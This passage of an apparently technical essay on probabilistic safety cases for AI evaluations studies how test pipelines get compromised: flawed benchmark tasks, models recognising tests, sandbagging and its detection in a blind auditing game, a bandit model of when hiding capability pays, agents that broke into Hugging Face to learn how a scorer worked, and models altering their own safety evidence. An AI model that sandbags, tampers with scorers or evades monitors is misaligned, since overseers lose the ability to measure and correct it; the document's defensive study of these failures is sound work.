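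The test record can't support a limit on δ, because a model that perfectly imitates a safe one would produce the same record. To defend a δ of 0.05 rather than 0.5, an assessor needs other evidence, such as experiments with models that researchers have trained to hide their capabilities.

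## How likely compromise is, and whether it goes with a dangerous model

The bounds in the previous sections depend mainly on how often the evaluation pipeline is compromised and on whether compromise is more common when the model is dangerous. In the running example, with a 5% rate of compromise, the probability of danger after a pass is 0.80% if compromise is unrelated to danger and 5.6% if it occurs only with dangerous models. A pass gives almost no information about either the rate or the relationship, so an assessor needs other evidence to choose between such figures. Most evidence published so far is about how common faults are, and much less is about which models benefit from them.

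### Faulty tasks in three benchmarks

In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring) found faults in a large share of the tasks.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must fix a fault in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them, in which at least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests or descriptions. For example, one test imports a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

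The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Problems with broken tests are likely to end up in such a group. If the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, or 16.4%, which is the lowest share consistent with the audit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were invalid.

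OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks, and engineers counted 249 in a separate review. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so neither would have found broken tasks that the filter missed.

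The third audit covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, bringing the share with fatal errors to 42%.

For a safety case, whether a fault raises or lowers scores matters as much as how often it occurs. Most of the flaws found in the SWE-bench Verified audit cause correct answers to fail, which makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. But models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning drew on release notes that revealed an unstated requirement.

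SWE-bench Pro also has faults in both directions. OpenAI's best reported pass rate is 80.3%, or 587 tasks, which leaves 144 failures. If 200 tasks are broken, that model must have passed at least 56 of them, and if 249 are broken, at least 105. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers gave this as the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%, so two careful reviews of the same tasks differed by more than a factor of two. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that some models also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past changes.

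Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an entry in an index of AI posts, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly the same. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone comparing models, but it helps a safety case much less, because a safety case usually compares one model's score with a fixed threshold.

### From flawed tasks to a wrong verdict

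None of these percentages is the probability of compromise. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least half the tasks in a test, and 30% of the tasks reject every correct answer. A model that can solve 60% of sound tasks will score 42% and be wrongly cleared, while one that can solve 80% will score 56% and be flagged. The test will clear every model that can solve less than 71.4% of sound tasks. If 16.4% of the tasks were broken in this way, the cutoff would be 59.8%.

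To turn a flaw rate into δ, the compromise rate given danger, the assessor therefore needs to know how far above the threshold dangerous models tend to be. This type of error can easily hide a small excess but not a large one, so it is least likely to hide the most capable models. The exception is a tool that breaks every task, which hides all models equally. Deliberate underperformance probably has the opposite effect, because more capable models are better at it. An assessor who worries mostly about faulty tasks has some grounds for treating compromise as unrelated to danger, or even as rarer among the most dangerous models.

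The audits give an estimate of the share of faulty tasks in benchmarks built like these three. Dangerous-capability tests are often private, and their makers may take more care. But SWE-bench Verified was the product of a clean-up in which three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and at least 82 flawed ones remained. An assessor who assumes a flaw rate of a few per cent for an unaudited test needs a reason to think the test is much better than SWE-bench Verified.

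### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. According to the trade news site Forkast, Apollo found it in 2026 in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't form a trend.

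Most such rates count only verbalized awareness, where the model writes that it may be in a test. Anthropic reported a significantly higher verbalized rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models, and found that Claude Mythos 5's awareness was significant and not always verbalized. The verbalized rate can be misleading. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this rate had improved since the previous version, but that other analysis suggested Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, that model verbalized awareness more than recent models did, but data from Petri, a tool in which one model tests another, suggested the reverse, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong.

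Even an accurate rate would be hard to use, because it describes individual samples and the assessor needs a probability for the whole evaluation. Suppose a model underperforms whenever it recognises a test, recognises 41.1% of samples, and would be detected if it did its best on any one of ten tasks. If it recognises each task independently, it escapes detection only by recognising all ten, which has a probability of about 0.014%. If the tasks share the feature that reveals they are tests, so that the model recognises all or none, the probability is 41.1%.

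Recognition compromises an evaluation only if it also leads the model to underperform without anyone noticing. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its written reasoning was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information. An assessor might therefore set the probability that underperformance goes unnoticed at 1.

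The remaining factor is how often a dangerous model that recognises a test would choose to underperform, which no published work has measured. Anthropic found that awareness and reasoning about grading had only modest effects on Opus 4.8's behaviour, but it considers that model low-risk, and δ concerns dangerous models. The awareness rate is the best-measured part of the calculation. If it is 41.1% for the whole evaluation, a 10% chance of underperforming makes δ about 0.04 and the probability of danger after a pass 0.70%. A 100% chance of underperforming raises that probability nearly sevenfold, to 4.7%.

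### A blind test of sandbagging detection

The frequency of sandbagging would matter less if auditors could reliably catch it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they can. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which were sandbagging. Two underperformed unless the input contained a hidden "password", which let the red team prove that the ability was still there. The other three were benign, but two of them had odd behaviors meant to arouse suspicion.

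In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models on correct answers. The table gives the team's confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
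|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It wrongly flagged all three benign models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase it said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The red team had trained Cedar to copy the output of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Mahran's theorem about exact imitation does not show whether real models can hide their abilities that well. Cedar's imitation was imperfect, since the probes responded to it, but it was good enough to fool people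 who read only the transcripts.

Yew failed because the blue team expected more from a model of its apparent size and mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

The second phase included too few models to show whether a flag is evidence of sandbagging. The blue team flagged two of the three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers, which at face value makes a flag slight evidence of innocence. But the exact 95% interval for a detection rate based on one detection in two attempts ranges from about 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say that ten models across a practice game and the final one, with a single blue team, cannot yield detection rates. The blue team may also have exaggerated its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence to win. The red team trained the sandbagging in directly, as a malicious developer might. A model that underperformed strategically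 without such training could be easier to catch, if its written reasoning included the plan, or harder, if it adapted to the auditors.

### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

The most useful result was that fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak, so the Oak result comes from analysis after the game. Demonstrations from other tests worked on Cedar but not on Oak, which sandbagged on only one test.

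Training was a poorer detector because it also improved honest models such as Baobab, which gained 10 percentage points on a set of hard science questions. Training raised Oak's score on a hacking test by about 35 points, but its password raised it by only 13, so much of the gain from training was not hidden ability.

A safety case can often do without detection. If the developer trains the model on a demonstration and judges it by the higher score, any extra skill the model gains from the training makes the test stricter, and the main drawback is that more safe models fail. This tradeoff seems worthwhile in the running example. If the training cuts δ from 0.5 to 0.05 but also halves the pass rate of safe models, from 0.95 to 0.475, the probability of danger after a pass falls from 5.6% to 1.6%.

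However, the 0.05 figure is invented, and the experiment can't support it. From two successes in two attempts, we can be 95% confident only that the method fails on at most 78% of such models. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model, and a developer testing the strongest model in existence would not have one.

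### When underperforming pays

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) offers some theoretical guidance on when a model would have a reason to sandbag. It treats an evaluation as a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain rewards. The agent takes 50 tests and earns points for dangerous performance. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise, it can act without supervision for some further number of steps.

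In their numerical example, the most dangerous action earns 78.4 points on average and the safest earns 2.4. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the agent has 90 points with one test to go. Scores come in tens, so it survives only by scoring zero, which the safest action does 95% of the time and the most dangerous 1%. If 100 free steps follow, survival is worth about 7,840 points. The safest action then has an expected value of about 7,440 points, while the most dangerous has a slightly negative one because the agent loses its existing points if it fails. An agent that maximises points will therefore avoid the most dangerous action on this test.

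Dyer and colleagues prove a general condition of this kind. The agent becomes more willing to hold back as the period of freedom grows longer, as that freedom becomes more valuable, and as holding back does more to improve its chance of survival.

They also construct a statistical test that uses only scores to distinguish such an agent from an incompetent one that always takes the safest action. With a lenient threshold of 500 points, the test separates them almost perfectly, however long the period of freedom. With a threshold of 100, it becomes almost useless once the agent expects 100 free steps, because an agent that can lose hardly any points has to take the safest action nearly all the time, so its scores look like those of the incompetent agent.

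In the base model, a strict threshold is the cautious choice for a safety case because it catches more dangerous models if they all do their best. But in the bandit model, it also gives a misaligned agent the strongest reason to hide and makes the hiding hardest to detect. Dyer and colleagues suggest keeping the agent from learning how strict the threshold is or how much freedom it might be given afterwards. They concede that a sophisticated agent might anticipate their test and evade it.

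The model assumes a misaligned, fully informed agent, so it doesn't supply a number for δ. It is useful because it links compromise to danger. An agent without dangerous abilities has nothing to conceal, so only dangerous AI models underperform strategically, as in the 5.6% case. It also implies that δ depends on both the AI model and the testing arrangement, and that a developer who changes the threshold can't reuse the old figure.

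### Tampering with the scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded in August that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Together with the cheating METR had found in GPT-5.6 Sol, the attack shows that interference with scoring happens in practice.

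Neither case gives a rate for tampering that lowers scores, which is the kind that would undermine a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Agents that study a scorer in order to do well raise their scores, and in a test of dangerous capabilities a higher score looks worse. They could use the same skills to lower their scores, but they would need a separate motive. When an evaluation rewards good behaviour, an agent that learns what the scorer rewards will look safer than it is. Evidence that agents take an interest in scorers therefore counts more heavily against a claim that a model is aligned than against a claim that it lacks an ability.

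After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This appears to be a large improvement in the newer, more capable model, which would count against the view that misconduct rises with capability.

But Astra may also have been better at recognising the test. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. The two explanations have opposite implications for δ, but either would produce the 0%. Comparing visible misconduct across models therefore can't settle whether compromise is more likely when the model is dangerous.

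A correction to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a small example of a check missing a compromise. Anthropic had screened the model's results on BrowseComp, a web-browsing benchmark, for "unintended solutions". An improved screen later flagged three more in one setting and 11 in another. Anthropic reran the 11 problems after removing the leaked answers, and the model still solved eight of them.

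That rerun is a rare direct measurement of the true success rate on compromised runs, which the earlier bounds on faulty records had to leave open. The model succeeded on eight of the 11 problems and failed on three, so counting all 11 as failures or all as successes would have been wrong. Eleven problems are too few to establish the rate for other tests, but the method takes few resources, and an evaluator who finds cheating can repeat it.

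### Models that help to produce their own safety evidence

Tampering can also affect safety evidence other than scores, because AI systems help to produce it. For example, OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro relied partly on agents built on Codex, OpenAI's own coding system. In that case, human engineers provided an independent check by reviewing the same tasks, and they found more faults.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They note that the agent could act on the safety case itself by manipulating the evidence, influencing the review, making the argument too complicated for the decision-maker to follow, or creating pressure to accept it. Unreliability could also corrupt the case without any intent.

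They recommend that when a system can take part in its own assurance, the safety case must address how far anyone can trust the documents the system helped to make. They also propose testing whether the decision-maker can explain the argument, predict from it and challenge it, to guard against documents that persuade without being understood. The scenario provides no frequencies, and they had not yet tried those tests on anyone.

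Existing safety cases barely address how likely compromise is. The earlier review of Google DeepMind's case found that it did not consider that a model might attack the integrity of the evaluation pipeline, which Barrett and colleagues noted among their objections. An assessor relying on such a case has no evidence for any upper limit on the probability of tampering, and should not take the omission to mean that the probability is zero.

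### Planting compromises on purpose

Developers could get better numbers by experiment. One team introduces compromises into a pipeline, such as a broken tool, an altered grader, edited logs or a model trained to sandbag. Another team audits the pipeline without knowing what, if anything, is wrong. The share of planted compromises that the auditors miss estimates their miss rate.

If they catch 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, by the same calculation that earlier required 149 models for a rate of 2%. They need 93 trials for the same conclusion if they miss one, and 124 if they miss two. To show with the same confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, they need 299 trials without a miss.

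This takes a lot of work when the compromise is a sandbagging model. The first phase of the auditing game took 32 person-hours per model, and at that pace 59 sandbagging models would take nearly 1,900 person-hours to audit. Fifty-nine versions of the same broken tool would take less work, but they would count as closer to one trial than to 59.

The experiment measures how often auditors miss a compromise, not how often pipelines are compromised. It therefore shows how much a clean audit should reassure the assessor. Suppose that δ is 0.5 before the audit, compromise occurs only with dangerous models, and the auditors miss 5% of compromises and never raise a false alarm. The probability of danger is then 5.6% after a pass alone and 0.41% after a pass and a clean audit.

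That figure holds only if the real compromises resemble the planted ones. The next table covers the case where some share of the real compromises are of a kind nobody thought to plant, and the auditors miss all of those.

| Share of real compromises unlike any planted | Probability of danger after a pass and a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.41% |
| 10% | 0.96% |
| 25% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.1% |
| 100% | 5.6% |

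If even a tenth of compromises are unfamiliar, the probability of danger more than doubles, and planting additional familiar ones can't bring it back down. The 59 trials provide a statistical guarantee for the first row, but choosing a row requires judging how imaginative the planting team was compared with whatever might attack or break the pipeline in practice. Cedar is a reason for caution, because the blue team did fairly well against simpler sandbagging models in the practice game and then missed a better imitation.

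Some of the trials must use sound pipelines, because auditors who flag every pipeline would catch all 59 compromised ones without being able to tell them from sound ones. If auditors flag two-thirds of sound pipelines, as the blue team did with benign models in its second phase, a clean audit becomes rare even when nothing is wrong, and the 0.41% in the first row rises to 0.98%.

Running the pipeline on models known to be dangerous, as described earlier for the 2% miss rate, could also bound δ directly, but only if each model has an incentive to defeat the test. A model with a dangerous capability but no tendency to hide it will show it in the evaluation, so testing any number of such models would not measure δ for a scheming model.

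## Choosing a contamination model and using its bound in a deployment decision

Few pipelines have an experiment that determines δ, the compromise rate given danger. An assessor still has to choose one of the sets of probabilities described earlier, decide how large to make it, and advise on whether to deploy. Knowing how the pipeline could fail is often enough to choose the set. Choosing its size is harder, and if no evidence supports a particular size, the assessor can work backwards from the decision.

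### Choosing the set

The choice takes five steps:

1. Name what may be wrong: the prior, the records, or the model's behaviour under test. Prior contamination covers only a doubtful prior.
2. Decide whether the error can depend on danger. A broken tool that stops every model calls for a single compromise rate. An error that a dangerous model could cause or exploit calls for a limit on δ, or for joint contamination if the prior is in doubt too.
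3. Decide whether the error's strength is limited. If dangerous models might pass a few times as often as the assessor thought, but no more than that, a density-ratio class fits. If a model could defeat the test outright, the assessor needs an additive set, such as joint contamination or a total variation ball.
4. Set the radius from evidence, such as regraded records or audits of planted compromises.
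5. Where no such evidence exists, report the breakdown contamination, the smallest amount of contamination at which the safety claim no longer meets its threshold.

An assessor who is unsure at step 2 or 3 should assume that the error depends on danger and has no limit. With 5% compromise, wrongly assuming that the error is independent of danger gives a bound of 0.80% instead of 5.6%. The opposite mistake may lead to an unnecessary audit or a delayed release.

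Most assessments will stall at step 4. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* interprets ε as the probability that a source of information is unreliable, but points out that clean data can't reveal how much contamination a system will meet in use. It therefore treats ε as a protection budget and tunes it on held-out data chosen to differ from the rest. In one experiment, the researchers trained a house-price model on the eastern half of California, tested it on the west, and chose ε by holding out geographic blocks within the east. An evaluator could similarly hold back one family of planted compromises, prepare the auditors on the others, and count how many of the unfamiliar family they miss.

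Separate errors also add up, by a formula in the same paper. If the base model may be off by 2% and a further 5% of cases may be contaminated, the total error can reach 0.02 + 0.05 − 0.02 × 0.05, or 6.9%.

### Working backwards from a 1% limit

Suppose that deploying the model in the running example brings a benefit of 1 unit, but causes 100 units of harm on average if the model is dangerous. Deployment is worthwhile when 100 × P(D | pass) is less than 1, so the probability of danger must be below 1%. The base model gives a probability of 0.23%, which is well within this limit. How wrong could the base model be before we can no longer claim that the probability is below 1%?

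Masten and Poirier (2017), in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, describe breakdown analysis as reversing the usual order of analysis, since the analyst fixes a conclusion and looks for the weakest assumptions that support it. They credit Horowitz and Manski with the idea of a breakdown point for a single assumption. *Breakdown Analysis for Instrumental Variables with Binary Outcomes* (2025) defines the breakdown point as the edge of the "robust region", the range of violations under which the conclusion still holds.

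For epsilon-contamination, the calculation sets the upper bound equal to 1%. Let L be the highest probability of a pass that the contamination can give to a dangerous model. Then

(1 − ε) × 0.002 + εL = 0.01 × [(1 − ε) × 0.857 + εL]

which rearranges to

ε ÷ (1 − ε) = 0.00657 ÷ 0.99L

With prior contamination, L = 0.02 and ε = 24.9%. With joint contamination, L = 1 and ε = 0.66%. If compromise is independent of danger and occurs at rate c, solving 0.002 + 0.098c = 0.01 × (0.857 + 0.143c) gives c = 6.8%.

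The values depend heavily on the limit:

| Limit on the probability of danger after a pass | Prior contamination | Independent compromise | Joint contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 24.9% | 6.8% | 0.66% |
| 2% | 43.6% | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 68.3% | 45.0% | 4.1% |

A limit below 0.23% has no breakdown value, since the claim fails even if the pipeline is perfect.

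### Why 6.8% and 0.66% are nearly the same

The independent and joint figures differ by a factor of ten, but the claims are almost equally fragile. Out of 10,000 models, 66 are contaminated at the joint breakdown value, and in the worst case all 66 are dangerous and pass. The other 9,934 follow the base model and include 993 dangerous ones, so the 66 make up 6.2% of the 1,059 dangerous models. When compromise is independent of danger, δ is 6.8% because the same rate applies to dangerous and safe models. The breakdown value of δ is also 6.8% if only dangerous models have compromised pipelines and the prior stays at 10%.

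The remaining gap arises because joint contamination also raises the prior slightly. Masten and Poirier's method for two assumptions makes the trade between prior and pipeline explicit. Instead of one breakdown point, they calculate a frontier, a curve of the weakest combinations that still support the conclusion. In the running example, with compromise confined to dangerous models, the frontier passes through these points:

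| Prior probability of danger | Highest δ that keeps the claim within 1% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16.6% |
| 10% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 1.9% |
| 30% | 0.24% |
| 32.4% | 0% |

The last row is equivalent to the 24.9% figure, because that much prior contamination raises the prior probability of danger from 10% to 32.4% while leaving the test fully trusted. A developer who reports only the 24.9% is using the end of the curve that assumes the pipeline cannot be compromised.

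Because the frontier is an estimate, Masten and Poirier recommend drawing a lower confidence band for it, so that sampling error doesn't make a conclusion look more robust than it is. If a sound pipeline might miss 5% of dangerous models instead of 2%, the highest δ at a 10% prior drops from 6.8% to 3.8%.

The choice of units also affects how much evidence an assessor will ask for. To show with 95% confidence that auditors miss at most 0.66% of compromises, they would have to catch all of 453 planted ones. For a miss rate of 6.8%, catching all of 43 is enough. Suppose that every dangerous model has a compromised pipeline, so that only the audit can reveal the danger, and that auditors never flag a sound pipeline. The probability of danger after a pass and a clean audit then stays below 1% for priors up to 12% if the miss rate is 6.8%, and for priors up to 59% if it is 0.66%. The additional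 410 trials protect against error in the prior, so an assessor with good grounds for the 10% prior doesn't need them.

### Three pipelines

| Pipeline | Can the error depend on danger? | Is its strength limited? | Quantity to bound | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty graders | Possibly, if graders handle some models' answers worse | Usually | Pass rate of dangerous models, as a multiple of 0.02 | 4.3 |
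| Model may recognise tests | Yes | No | δ | 6.8% |
| Model helped to build or run the pipeline | Yes | No | δ, from evidence the model could not alter | 6.8% |

A density-ratio class suits the first pipeline if the only worry is that the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, while the model is trying and the grader still catches most successes. The claim then holds until dangerous models pass 4.3 times as often as the base model assumes, or 8.6% of the time. An evaluator can test the pass rate by running the pipeline on models known to have the capability. If it flags all 34 of 34 such models, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the pass rate is no higher than 8.6%. These models' answers should resemble those of the model under assessment, given how much Fiedler's automated judges varied from one model to the next. If the suspected fault is a dead tool that fails every answer, the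 assessor should instead use the 6.8% for independent compromise, because the fault's strength has no limit.

In the second pipeline, the grader works but the model may recognise the test. The 34 known models then help only if they also had a reason to underperform. Apollo Research reported a 41.1% rate of evaluation awareness for GPT-6 Astra. If that rate applied to a whole evaluation, and underperformance always went unnoticed, the claim would fail once a dangerous model that recognised the test deliberately underperformed more than about one time in six. Without a measurement of how often such a model would underperform, the assessor should report the breakdown value and whatever the developer did to lower δ, such as fine-tuning the model on correct demonstrations.

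The third pipeline is the hardest. If the model under test wrote some of the test code or scored some of the answers, it may also have affected the logs an auditor would read. The assessor should set aside all evidence the model could have altered, and if nothing else remains, δ could be 1. With δ = 1, a pass leaves the upper probability of danger at 10.5%, slightly above the prior.

Rechecking part of the work can lower δ. Suppose a dangerous model would need to falsify at least ten scores to pass, and people rescore a random quarter of the answers from transcripts the model could not edit. The chance that the check misses all ten false scores is 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. This is within the 6.8%, but it leaves little more than one percentage point for sandbagging, which rescoring can't detect. Having someone else rebuild and rerun the affected parts would be better, and would turn the third pipeline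 into the second.

### Deciding by the worst case

Comparing the upper probability with the 1% limit is a special case of a decision rule called Γ-maximin. Under this rule, the decision-maker calculates each option's lowest expected value over Γ, the set of distributions, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) presents this as the best strategy in a game against nature where nature picks the distribution that is worst for the player. Conservative Bayesian inference applies the rule to two options, "accept" and "reject".

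Other rules use the same set differently. Suppose joint contamination is 1%, so the probability of danger after a pass is between 0.23% and 1.4%. Deploying is then worth between −0.40 and +0.77 units, and withholding the model is worth 0.

| Rule | What it selects | 1% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | Best worst case | Withhold | Withhold |
| Γ-maximax | Best best case | Deploy | Deploy |
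| Maximality | Every option that no other beats under all distributions | Both remain | Both remain |
| Minimax regret | Smallest possible shortfall from the better option | Deploy | Withhold |

Maximality assumes less than the other rules, but here it doesn't choose between deploying and withholding. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (2024) addresses this problem by studying "budgeted" rules, which return at most a fixed number of options. In the example, minimax regret favours deployment at 1% contamination, because wrongly deploying could lose up to 0.40 units in expectation, while wrongly withholding could lose up to 0.77. Its breakdown value is 1.3%, twice that of Γ-maximin.

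The case for Γ-maximin is strongest when the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and suffered by people other than the developer. A developer who uses Γ-maximax then benefits from its optimism while others bear much of the risk. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, object to the original minimax rule, which considers every possible state of the world. They call it extremely pessimistic because it treats nature as a malevolent opponent that reacts to each choice, regardless of the evidence. This criticism has less force here because Γ-maximin restricts the opponent to a set of probability distributions shaped by the evidence, and because a model that recognises tests may in fact be choosing its answers in order to pass.

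This kind of protection can reduce average accuracy. When *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* compared ways of training a classifier for online comments, ordinary training was right 89.1% of the time overall but only 2.2% of the time on the worst-served group. A method that prepared for the worst mix of groups reached 45.6% on that group, and adding a contamination allowance raised that to 51.6%, with 82.8% overall. Losing about six points of overall accuracy looks worthwhile in that case. The same paper finds that its method can be too conservative if the allowance is large and no contamination occurs.

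### Does the worst case block every deployment?

With unlimited harm, it does. The worst-case expected loss under contamination, before any conditioning on evidence, is

(1 − ε) × expected loss under the base model + ε × greatest possible loss

If the greatest possible loss is infinite, the total is also infinite for any ε above zero. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* avoids this by confining the contamination to a bounded region that holds most of the data and limiting the remaining tail separately. A developer who wants a usable answer likewise has to set a ceiling on the harm and justify it.

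A decision rule can permanently rule out deployment even when the harm is finite. With joint contamination of 5%, a pass leaves the upper probability at 6.0%, so Γ-maximin permits deployment only if the harm is less than about 17 times the benefit, and a stricter test hardly raises that limit. Salako and Muhammad find a starker case, in which an assessor has observed one failure and needs 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will succeed. Enough successes will eventually meet this requirement if the assessor's strong prior evidence places the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, but no number of successes will meet it if the evidence only places the rate below 3 in 10,000.

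These refusals are sometimes correct, but they often depend on the assessor having considered only a few options. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer could also release the model to a small group of monitored users, for a benefit of 0.4 units and a harm of 5 units if it is dangerous. At 5% contamination, the worst case is −5.0 units for full deployment, 0 for withholding and +0.10 for the limited release, so Γ-maximin selects the limited release. *Friend or Foe* (2025) analyses how to delegate to an AI of unknown alignment and similarly concludes that designers who put intermediate weight on the worst case do best with hedged choices, which lie between trusting the AI and distrusting it.

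The calculation also assumes that withholding the model causes no loss. Barrett and colleagues' proposed questions for decision-makers include what would be lost by declining or delaying deployment. If delay causes a loss of 1 unit, perhaps because the model would have helped to fix security flaws, the limit on the probability of danger rises from 1% to 2%, and the joint breakdown value rises from 0.66% to 1.5%. A developer can easily exaggerate the losses from delay, so they need the same scrutiny as the rest of the case.

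### When a test makes the range wider

Another objection to sets of probabilities is that evidence can increase uncertainty whatever it turns out to be. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) repeats an example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half. After the first toss, whether it lands heads or tails, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

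This is dilation in the strict sense. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines dilation as occurring when the updated range contains the original range whatever is observed. Joint contamination of 5% does not produce dilation in the running example. The probability of danger starts between 9.5% and 14.5%, and moves to between 0.22% and 6.0% after a pass or between 50% and 77% after a failure. Both updated ranges are wider than the original, but neither contains it.

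Dilation does occur if the assessor is sure of the 10% prior and of how safe models behave, but sets no limit on how dangerous models score. A pass then widens the 10% to a range from 0% to 10.5%, and a failure widens it to one from 0% to 69%.

This is a serious problem for worst-case decisions. Suppose the harm is only 9.8 times the benefit, so that deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is below 10.2%. Before the test, the developer would deploy. After it, Γ-maximin forbids deployment whether the model passes or fails. If the developer instead chooses a strategy before the test, deploying regardless of the result is worth 0.02 units in the worst case, and deploying only after a pass is worth −0.025. The best plan is therefore to ignore the test, but a developer who looks at the result will abandon that plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*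 calls this time inconsistency and identifies exactly when ignoring the information is the minimax choice. *When Ignorance is Bliss* notes that it cannot happen with a single distribution.

*Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) remarks that in such examples either the first belief looks too precise or the later one too vague. It proposes adding degrees of confidence over the probabilities themselves, which largely removes the widening at the highest level. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* shows that the result depends on the updating rule, and that some rules have the opposite fault of narrowing the range whatever the outcome.

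Dilation does limited practical damage to a safety case. The upper probability after a pass falls below the prior once the assessor can bound δ below about 95%, and a claim with a 1% limit needs a much lower δ anyway. Dilation is a sign that the assessor has no useful information about the pipeline. A sensible response is to settle the decision rule and investigate the pipeline before running the test.

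### Regulating with sets of probabilities

A regulator faces a similar problem, but developers can also plan around the rule. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who sees only a system's outputs. A provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence, whose value depends on how the system performs on test data. Ideally, the set of licences makes entry profitable for every compliant provider and unprofitable for all others.

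They prove that this is possible if and only if the non-compliant distributions of test evidence form a credal set, meaning a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. This holds for a limit on a single average, such as a violation rate, but usually not for a checklist. Suppose a checklist requires a violation rate below 1% on each of two tests. One model scores 1.6% on the first test and 0% on the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. If a provider sends each request to one of the two models with equal probability, the combined system scores 0.8% on both tests and passes, even though neither model has improved.

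The regulator can close this gap by also prohibiting every mixture of prohibited systems, but then some providers who meet the original requirement can no longer show it. Singh and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the provider. They start from the hypothesis that the system is non-compliant, and set the permitted chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis equal to the entry fee divided by the maximum value of a licence. In one of their experiments the fee was 15 and the maximum value was 250, which allows a 6% chance. Setting the chance this way deters a provider who cares about profit, but it doesn't take into account the harm a bad system would do. To get a 1% chance, the regulator would have to set the fee at a hundredth of the maximum licence value.

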